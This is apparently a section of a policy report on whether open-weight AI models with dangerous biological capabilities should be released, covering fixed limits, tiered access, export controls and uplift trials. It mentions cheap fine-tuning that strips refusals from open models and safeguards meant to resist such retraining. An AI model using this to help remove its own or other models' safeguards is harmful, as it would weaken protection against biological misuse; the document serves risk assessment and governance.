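A fixed limit bars a developer from publishing the weights of any model that can do certain dangerous things, whatever textbooks, search engines or other models already offer. Its supporters do not necessarily object to all open-weight releases. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

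Dario Amodei made a similar distinction in a post on Anthropic's website, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He instead proposed mandatory tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks, with an exemption for weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. He wrote that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

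Amodei did not say which test results would make a capability dangerous, or what should happen to a model that has it. Mandatory tests can affect releases only if some result would block a release, so his position seems to imply a limit without setting one. He also did not say whether testers would compare a model with anything else.

### Total danger and added danger

An uplift rule limits p1 − p0, the amount a model adds to an attacker's chance of success. But the number of successful attacks depends on p1 and the number of attempts. If 1,000 people try and each has a 16% chance with the new model, about 160 succeed, whether 50 or 140 would have succeeded without it. Supporters of a fixed limit argue that society has to cope with all 160 attacks, so a release threshold should be based on the total.

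In a single release decision, the developer controls only the difference the model makes. If 140 people would succeed anyway and withholding the model prevents 20 more successes, the rule should count those 20. This argument against a fixed limit is less convincing for a long series of decisions, because small increases add up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this complaint about gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article in Transformer. They say that OpenAI tied its decision to "a moving target", and that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar ability but no comparable evaluations.

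The case for a fixed limit is stronger because released weights cannot be recalled. A comparison at release covers only the model's uplift on that date, but people can keep using the model for years, with better supporting software and further training. Tse and colleagues, who favour marginal-risk analysis, accept that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm may follow. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives an example from image generation. People discovered that Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce child sexual abuse material only after its release, and copies kept circulating after its withdrawal. The article concludes that developers must find out whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold before they publish it.

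Amodei worries about biology because of the size of the possible harm. Capable models, he argues, may let people quickly weaponise pandemic viruses with widely available materials. Defence, he says, takes years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, it would be unsafe to wait for a first attack to learn where the limit should be.

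### Tiers of release

Most supporters of a fixed limit would allow some forms of access between free download and secrecy. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model in proportion to its demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use a model without obtaining its weights. A model that no arrangement makes safe "must not be released at all".

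To support a more open tier, a developer would present something like a safety case, which sets out specific claims about a model, the evidence for them and the reasoning connecting the two. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, with help from biologists and security agencies. They do not propose a numerical threshold for biology, and they show why specialists might struggle to agree on one. A US National Academies report focused on biological design tools found that these could not independently produce a pandemic pathogen. A RAND report focused on language models warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. Both reports concluded that AI could not yet fully automate the creation of a biological threat, but the National Academies report could support continued monitoring, while the RAND report could support more active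 prevention.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give more detailed rules for assigning a tier. They rate a system on four axes:

- its capability, judged by training compute, benchmarks and, above all near the top tier, tests of dangerous capabilities
- its autonomy, from answering single prompts to acquiring resources or changing its own deployment
- the consequences of failure or misuse in its field, which would push a biological design tool upwards
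- its intended use and demonstrated safety, including whether its safeguards survive hostile retraining

A system's overall tier is the highest tier it receives on any axis, so a small model for designing proteins could face strict controls even if it performs poorly at everything else. If a developer has not yet shown that a system is safe, or testers have removed its safeguards, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the developer provides the evidence. Toh and Jain would have an independent body certify the tier, because self-assessment lacks verification and statutory thresholds are slow and coarse.

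DeepSeek has adopted its own tiers. Zhang's April 2026 count of developers with safety policies did not include it, but on 3 December it published a policy that covers chemical and biological risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The company assigns a separate tier to each area of risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company also tests candidates for open release without the safeguards it runs on its servers.

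| Access to the weights | Özcan and colleagues | Toh and Jain | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download them | Models shown to be low-risk | Tier 1, for learning, and possibly the lower part of Tier 2 | L1: below the strongest open-weight model in that area |
| Extra conditions apply | Models above a threshold but with clear scientific value | Upper Tier 2, for research and development: registration, identity checks and monitoring | L2: at least equal to the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier; needs risk analysis, mitigation and committee approval |
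| The developer withholds them | Models that cannot be released safely | Tier 3: at or near the frontier | L3: at or above the frontier, unless the remaining risk is clearly below the company's red lines |

DeepSeek combines a fixed limit with a baseline of existing models. It compares a new model with others to decide how closely to examine the release, and uses its red lines to decide whether an L3 model can go ahead. The additional red-line analysis starts at L2, which leaves a gap at L1. Suppose the red line corresponds to a score of 60 on some measure of biological capability, another company has published a model that scores 70, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. The new model is L1 because it is weaker than the best open model. It must still pass a safety assessment, but unless that assessment identifies the problem, DeepSeek could publish a model that exceeds its own limit. Applying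 the red lines at every tier would close the gap.

Toh and Jain face a related problem. If "at or near the frontier" means the best models of the day, a model can drop out of Tier 3 only because better ones appear. The dangerous-capability tests they prefer at that boundary would prevent this, as long as the pass mark stays fixed.

### What the limit is fixed to

Critics can object that a fixed limit is still a comparison with a baseline. A model "can help a novice make a known agent" only if the novice does better with it than without it. Anthropic's policy, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, also implies a baseline because it calls for a compelling argument that there is "no significant increase" in the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm.

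Supporters can concede this and reply that the reference point need not move, as with OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Regulators can make the comparison once to set the limit, then test each model against it. Suppose novices with the tools of 2021 score 20% on a safe proxy test and trained biologists score 60%. A regulator might prohibit the release of any model that raises novices' scores to 60%. In 2030, the regulator could apply the rule without testing a new control group that has only search tools.

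The reply resolves the logical objection, but any frozen baseline still has a practical drawback. If better textbooks and websites raise the search-only score to 55% by 2030, the rule would forbid a model that adds only five points. If they raise it to 60%, the rule would forbid a model that adds nothing. Supporters might accept the first result because they care about the total score, but the second suggests that a fixed limit needs occasional review against public sources other than AI models.

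A fixed limit also depends less on a baseline if it covers capabilities that few honest users need. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends reducing all models' ability to evade DNA screening. It suggests tiered access for designing DNA fragments and operating laboratory robots, since researchers have good uses for both. A limit on evading screening is easier to justify than one on biological knowledge in general, because it would hinder medicine very little.

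A written limit can still be hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the company decides case by case. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. A company that hosts its model can take this precaution by adding safeguards and still sell access, but the same uncertainty could stop the release of an open-weight model.

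### Developers in other countries

A limit in American law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing, and Americans can download Chinese models. Governments have more power over hosted models than over published files, which an export order cannot recall. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

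Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. He also wants tighter controls on advanced chips, partly to make it harder to train powerful models outside American jurisdiction.

The evidence on whether Chinese developers will keep releasing open weights is mixed. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted since January 2025 that developers would be forced to turn to closed models, yet the open releases have continued. But the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek has accepted in principle that it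 may have to withhold some weights, and that Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced ability to assist cyberattacks. It also cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

DeepSeek's commitment is also voluntary. Its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and an internal committee applies them and decides whether to invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Still, the policy weakens the claim that Chinese developers would never accept a limit. Supporters can add that a limit can be useful even if some developers don't adopt it. Few companies can train the most capable models, and if most of them hold back, attackers may have to wait longer for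 an equivalent open-weight model.

Within a single country, exempting open weights from the limit would defeat its purpose. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot prevent catastrophic misuse if it allows anyone to publish any open model. This seems right if open models are capable enough to cause the catastrophe.

### When competitors have passed the limit

Restricting access may also favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if its competitors had to withhold theirs. This conflict of interest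 is a reason to have someone else set the limit, but it does not show that a limit is unnecessary.

How much safety a company buys by withholding a model depends on which attackers can find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* represents this with a rate λ at which each group obtains one. If a model gives a group a benefit q, then releasing it now, instead of withholding it, raises the group's expected capability at a later time t by

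q × e^(−λt)

The paper's baseline assumptions put λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who might steal weights or build their own model, and 0.70 for defenders. For opportunists, who depend on easy access, it can be close to zero. After two years the formula gives these results:

| Group | λ per year | Share of the benefit that release adds after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 15% |
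| Defenders | 0.70 | 25% |
| Opportunists | About 0 | About 100% |

These rates are illustrative, and the paper does not derive them from biological cases. They show that withholding a model can still stop many people even if Mishcon de Reya is right about sophisticated attackers. The drawback is that defenders wait longer for the model than the most capable attackers do. Even if equal shares of attackers and defenders had the model, the effects would not be equal, because having the same model as the person who made a new virus does not make a hospital safe from it.

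The result depends on how competitors passed the limit. If they offer an equally dangerous model only as a hosted service, with monitoring and filters, opportunists still have no unrestricted copy, and publishing one could add a great deal. If a competitor has published the weights, opportunists can download them, and λ is no longer near zero for anybody with suitable hardware. Supporters of the limit then have a much weaker reply. They can say that a company which drops its limit after one breach will have none when the next, more dangerous model is ready, and that the company can lose less by hosting its model instead of publishing it. DeepSeek leaves itself that option. Inc. Russia explains that the company could refuse to publish a model's weights and still release it commercially through its website or API. But hosting does not suit a laboratory that must keep patient data on its own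 machines. If an equivalent model can already be downloaded, keeping the limit does more to preserve it for later release decisions than to protect anyone now.

### Delay, vetted access and lasting safeguards

Developers can also delay a release so that defenders get the model first. DeepSeek is considering staged publication for its L2 models. A delay gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Write μ for the yearly rate at which defenders finish and τ for the length of the delay in years. Under the assumptions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the chance that defenders finish in time is

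μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the rate for sophisticated attackers. The table uses the paper's value of 0.95 and two invented defences.

| Defence | Average time to deploy | Chance of success with a six-month delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 6 months | 52% | 68% |
| Vaccine | 3 years | 12% | 24% |

A delay that works reasonably well for software may therefore do little for biology. Better DNA screening might take less time than a vaccine, which would improve the odds that defenders are ready in time. Even then, opportunists get the model on the day the delay ends, so defenders need lasting protection in place by that day.

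Vetted access can continue indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues compare it with dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive genetic and health data and hold them to security standards. Letting verified users download a model still puts the weights on their computers, and one leak would make them public. Sandboxes avoid this, but researchers can do less with the model, and somebody has to pay to run and monitor them. These arrangements have to be in place before any open release, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), developers of biological tools often publish open components by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

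The remaining option is to publish weights with safeguards that survive modification. Besides data filtering, researchers have proposed training models to resist tampering, encrypting parameters so that only authorised users can change them, and removing hazardous knowledge after training. Özcan and colleagues describe these proposals as promising but early-stage. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test in which a method of locking the weights of genomic models made ordinary retraining less effective at restoring restricted virology abilities. Informed attackers still recovered some of them, so the article recommends the method only as a supplementary safeguard.

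Such safeguards could satisfy a fixed limit without an exception. If nobody can restore a dangerous ability at realistic cost, the model does not have that ability for the purposes of release. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists removing dangerous capabilities among DeepSeek's options when the remaining risk is unacceptable, along with pausing the release or substituting another version. A developer that chooses removal has to show that it will last against people who download the model and have years to try to reverse it, although its own testers may have only a few weeks.

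## Whether AI models help people more than search and textbooks do

All three release rules, even the fixed limit, depend on measuring how much models help people. The most direct method, which researchers took a few years to settle on, compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The results are now fairly clear for written tasks but not for laboratory tasks.

### Early studies of written plans

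In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to play bioterrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. For one to three hours, they put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights. One version still refused harmful requests, but other developers had spent about $200 training the second not to refuse.

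The original model almost always declined to answer, while the modified version nearly always tried. All but one participant found the modified version much more helpful. No participant obtained enough information to complete a plan, though one came very close.

No group worked with search alone, a gap that Kapoor and colleagues criticised. The exercise therefore shows how much the refusals withheld, but not how much the model added beyond search. Participants could also search the web, and Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that publications and online resources already contained enough to map out several feasible routes.

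*Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* summarises a study that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. Several dozen researchers with backgrounds in biology, computing or operational planning formed small teams and spent seven weeks planning a biological attack, some teams with language models and the others with only the internet. A panel of experts found major flaws in most of the plans, and its scores for the two sets of teams did not differ significantly.

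A team of people skilled in using language models got the highest score, but when the organisers read its chat logs, they found that its plan came from academic papers that anyone could read online. Someone comparing only the scores would have credited the model. Because participants worked in teams, RAND also had far fewer plans to compare than it had participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

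OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, which graders marked out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

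Neither gain was statistically significant, but this result depended on how many comparisons OpenAI made. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect one false positive even if there is no real effect. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. OpenAI applied this correction across its tasks and measures. It acknowledged in a footnote that a test of total accuracy alone would have been significant. It also argued that in tests for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be much worse than reporting a false positive.

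The trial can't show whether biology experts gain more than students, because the two groups used different models. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal or a technical error. The research version is the better guide to open-weight models.

Walsh (2024) thought that RAND and OpenAI may both have overstated their conclusions. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it studied only whether people could write a plan. OpenAI measured access to information in one kind of exercise, with a model that is now several generations old.

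### Novices, experts and written tests

By 2025, models were answering difficult questions about laboratory work better than most specialists. The best-known evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to examine practical troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by an organiser of a later laboratory trial.

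Virologists averaged 22% on the test, while the latest models of spring 2026 scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Even a model that outscores nearly all the experts gets about four in ten questions wrong. The scores are low partly because of the format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out every correct one. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024.

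The 94% figure compares a model with experts and does not measure how well a beginner performs when using that model. The test also provides a list of statements to choose from, which a beginner with a failed experiment would not have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the Beam model among the strongest on the same test, but describes the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report's score also covers only the 107 questions that need no images, although much laboratory work involves visual observation.

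The computer-based trial by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, either with AI models or with only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks under one condition or the other.

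On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, compared with 31.0% for the experts. On a test of molecular biology, the experts still scored higher than novices with models.

Across all the tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 12 percentage points, or a factor of about 3.4. The paper's higher figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is well above 1, so there is little doubt that models helped these people. It is less clear how far the result applies to other novices, because the written tests relied on only ten participants, and some participants in the study already had experience testing language models.

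One set of tasks showed no benefit. Participants scored 58.2% with the internet and 53.4% with models, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect this is why the models didn't help. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the right public source. The result is only suggestive because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

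Models working alone often did better than novices using the same models. Some novices presumably overruled good answers or asked for the wrong thing. This complicates any threshold based on a trial, because people may learn to use a model better after its release. The uplift would then grow without any change to the model.

Anthropic has run trials in which people write plans for a dangerous task and experts grade them. Zhang and colleagues note that in 2025 its trials with novices found notable uplift from Claude models, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They add that some earlier uplift studies involved only 8 to 10 people. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic set limits on such ratios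 in its 2025 system cards. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

These trials are fairly good evidence that people using the models of 2025 and 2026 write better answers and plans than people using search alone. The models helped novices and, in Anthropic's later trial, trained biologists too.

### Novices in a laboratory

Before 2026, published trials of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a trial of 153 people, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

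The internet-only group is closer to a true public-sources baseline than most control groups. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search answers, and only four people in the group reported occasionally using AI tools. The other group used AI models with the companies' safety filters off.

Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for a more dangerous process. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

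The main preregistered question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The data fit anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a rise of more than two and a half times. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems fair if "large" means roughly a fivefold increase, but the result doesn't rule out a doubling.

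The secondary results slightly favour the models. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was on a task that depends on careful handling, which 68.8% of the group with models completed, against 55.3% of the internet-only group. The difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

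Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models succeeded than of the internet-only group. The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the group with models succeeded on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, once they knew that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

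The trial left out parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks. The tasks were also separate, so nobody had to carry a project from beginning to end. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

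### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

Some readers took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people rarely write down. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND looked for evidence in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on one core task in which participants had to choose materials and a method at a computer before doing anything by hand.

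In the original analysis, 60 people in the group with models requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most people appeared to have made the right choices and then failed at the lab work.

The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested the right materials along with others, then used the wrong combination. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method.

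| People with models on this task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made choices that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those whose choices could have worked | 21% | 41% |

The hands-on part may therefore have been easier than it first appeared. If everyone who requested materials had made workable choices and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made good choices may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. The 41% also covers only people with models, so it does not measure uplift.

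The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues compared this advice with advice from 2026 models and found that the newer models no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and method, and a 2026 model recommends the right ones. The newer models also handled poorly written questions much better, which matters because novices write many of them.

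They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, and it weakens any argument that the 2025 result shows a permanent barrier. But they tested only the advice, and no novice has yet followed the better advice in a laboratory. People who get past one task because a mistake was corrected may then meet another obstacle that the 2025 trial hardly tested, because so few participants got that far.

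### Why written tests and laboratory results diverge

Part of the gap exists because experts write test questions and include the details needed to answer them. Beginners in the laboratory often don't know which details matter, so they ask the same model worse questions.

Beginners also find it hard to recognise a bad answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the computer-based trial, novices who used models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. A wrong answer loses one mark on a test, but in a laboratory it can spoil every later step that depends on it, and the person may not find out for days.

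The form of the help also matters. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy material looks like. Models can examine photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded one.

The results don't fit well with the idea that models supply facts and leave manual skill to the user. Models helped most clearly on the task that required careful handling, which the internet-only group also found easier than the researchers had expected. The best-documented failure was in choices that participants made at a computer. If hands-on skill had been the main barrier, the pattern should have been closer to the reverse. Developers can probably correct mistakes in such choices by training better models, so the gap between tests and laboratory results could narrow quickly.

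Practice with the models may matter too, although the evidence is mixed. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the handling task. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests may overestimate how much models help untrained people, while their own trial may underestimate what novices with more practice could do. Both could be true, and the trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

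Results can also differ between written tests. The models in the gpt-oss evaluation did worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures, but OpenAI found that all of them beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting.

Trained scientists seem to notice a similar gap. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Some newer tests try to approximate laboratory conditions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. Earlier tests often used images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations that people deal with every day. OpenAI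 reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but models still have weaknesses. A test like this should predict laboratory usefulness better than an exam does, but it doesn't include novices.

### What the interval means for a threshold

The laboratory estimate for a typical task is a ratio of 1.42. The researchers' statistical model gives a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85% chance that it is above 1, meaning that AI models help at all.

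The table shows what each value would mean for a task, assuming for illustration that 20 in 100 novices can complete it with the internet alone.

| Ratio | Novices in 100 who succeed with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74, the bottom of the interval | 15 | 5 fewer |
| 1.42, the estimate | 28 | 8 more |
| 2.62, the top of the interval | 52 | 32 more |

At the low end of the range, fewer people succeed with the model than without it, and at the high end, more than twice as many do. The trial therefore found no statistically significant benefit, but its results are compatible with a substantial one.

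Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that raises novices' success more than twofold. The estimate of 1.42 is under the limit, but the interval extends past it, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer may publish the model if a regulator has to show that the ratio is above 2, but not if the developer has to show that it is below 2.

If the limit were 3, the model would pass under either arrangement, because the whole interval is below 3. The 2025 trial is therefore reasonable evidence against very large uplift for novices using the models of that time on a single laboratory task, but it can't support a more precise conclusion.

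### When small gains multiply

A modest gain on each step can add up to a large one if a project has several steps and failure at any of them ends it. Suppose there are five steps, a model makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely, and the results of the steps are independent. The chance of completing the project then rises by

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

Suppose a novice must complete five steps, with a 50% chance of success at each step without the model and a 70% chance with it. The chance of completing all five is then about 3% (0.5⁵) without the model and about 17% (0.7⁵) with it. A critic could fairly say that a trial of single steps would understate this fivefold increase, because it would measure only the rise from 50% to 70%.

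The multiplication has a limit. Someone with an 80% chance of success at each step cannot become 1.4 times as likely to succeed at that step, because that would be 112%. Even perfect help would raise that person's overall chance only from 33% to 100%, about a threefold increase.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. People differ in patience, dexterity and background, so those who complete one step are more likely to complete the next. Suppose that a fifth of novices are very capable and gain nothing from the model, while the rest gain a lot:

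| Group | Share of novices | Chance at each step without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Others | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Average | | 50% | 70% |

The average chance of success at each step still rises by a factor of 1.4, from 50% to 70%. But the overall success rate rises only by a factor of 1.7, from about 13% to 21%. Most of the people who complete all five steps without the model are capable people it doesn't help, so the overall gain is no longer the product of the gains at each step.

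A single bad step can also cancel much of the gain. If a model multiplies the success rate by 1.4 at each of four steps but gives misleading advice that halves it at the fifth, the overall ratio is about 1.9. The reanalysis suggests something like this can happen, since wrong advice at one point ruled out success for many participants.

The laboratory trial provides a rough check on the multiplication. If the ratio of 1.42 applied independently to each of the three core tasks, people with models would have been about 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. Using a statistical model, the researchers instead estimated this ratio at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The check is rough because 1.42 is a prediction for a typical new task, and the models helped more with some of the actual tasks than with others. Still, it is a good reason to treat 5.4 as an illustration and not as an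 estimate of real uplift.

The uncertainty also multiplies across the five steps. Applying the two ends of the per-task interval to every step gives overall ratios of about 0.2 and 120, a range too wide to base any decision on. A fivefold rise in laboratory success would also not necessarily mean five times as many attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters expected that if a future version of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, though they had very little history on which to base that judgement.

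### The missing trial of 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best evidence about hands-on work concerns models that were more than a year old by the time of the reanalysis. Their age limits the value of this evidence more for closed models than for open ones. If open-weight models trail closed ones by the estimated 6 to 12 months, the trial tested systems roughly as capable as the open-weight models of early to mid-2026. It is less informative about later releases such as Kimi K3, or about models with further training in biology.

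Such trials are slow and expensive. Participants finished their last session in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. OpenAI found even its much shorter written trial expensive. Waiting for a laboratory trial of each new model would delay every release by many months, but a developer who relied instead on the latest published trial would nearly always be using results for older models.

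A new trial would also need to be larger. If 6.6% of people again succeed with the internet alone and a model doubles this to 13.2%, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2025 trial had about 76 in each group. Researchers could use fewer participants if they measured how far people get instead of how many finish, and the 2025 trial found its most consistent differences on that measure. But a regulator would then have to decide how much it matters that a model helps novices get further through a procedure that nearly all of them still fail to complete.

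## Whether tests before release show what a modified model can do

The 2025 laboratory trial tested particular models over one summer, but all three release rules require a developer to estimate, before releasing a model, what it will be able to do after future modifications.

### What recent evaluations found

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models for a 2026 study of biosecurity risks. In an interview for RAND's website, she called the models' capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She said removing the open-weight models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. She did not name the models or give a price. The $200 that developers spent on removing Llama 2's refusals is only a rough guide to the cost, because that model was far smaller than the leading ones of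 2026.

"Quite comparable" could mean equal or several months behind, and a release threshold might fall between the two. SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai published in June 2026, is a little more specific. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. If SaferAI is right about the lag, GLM-5.2 probably matches or exceeds GPT-5, the August 2025 model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, and so may be capable enough that OpenAI would require extra safeguards.

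Government institutes have published more detailed results, but mostly about hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns that these tests don't support conclusions about other capabilities, so they do not show how far open-weight models lag in biology.

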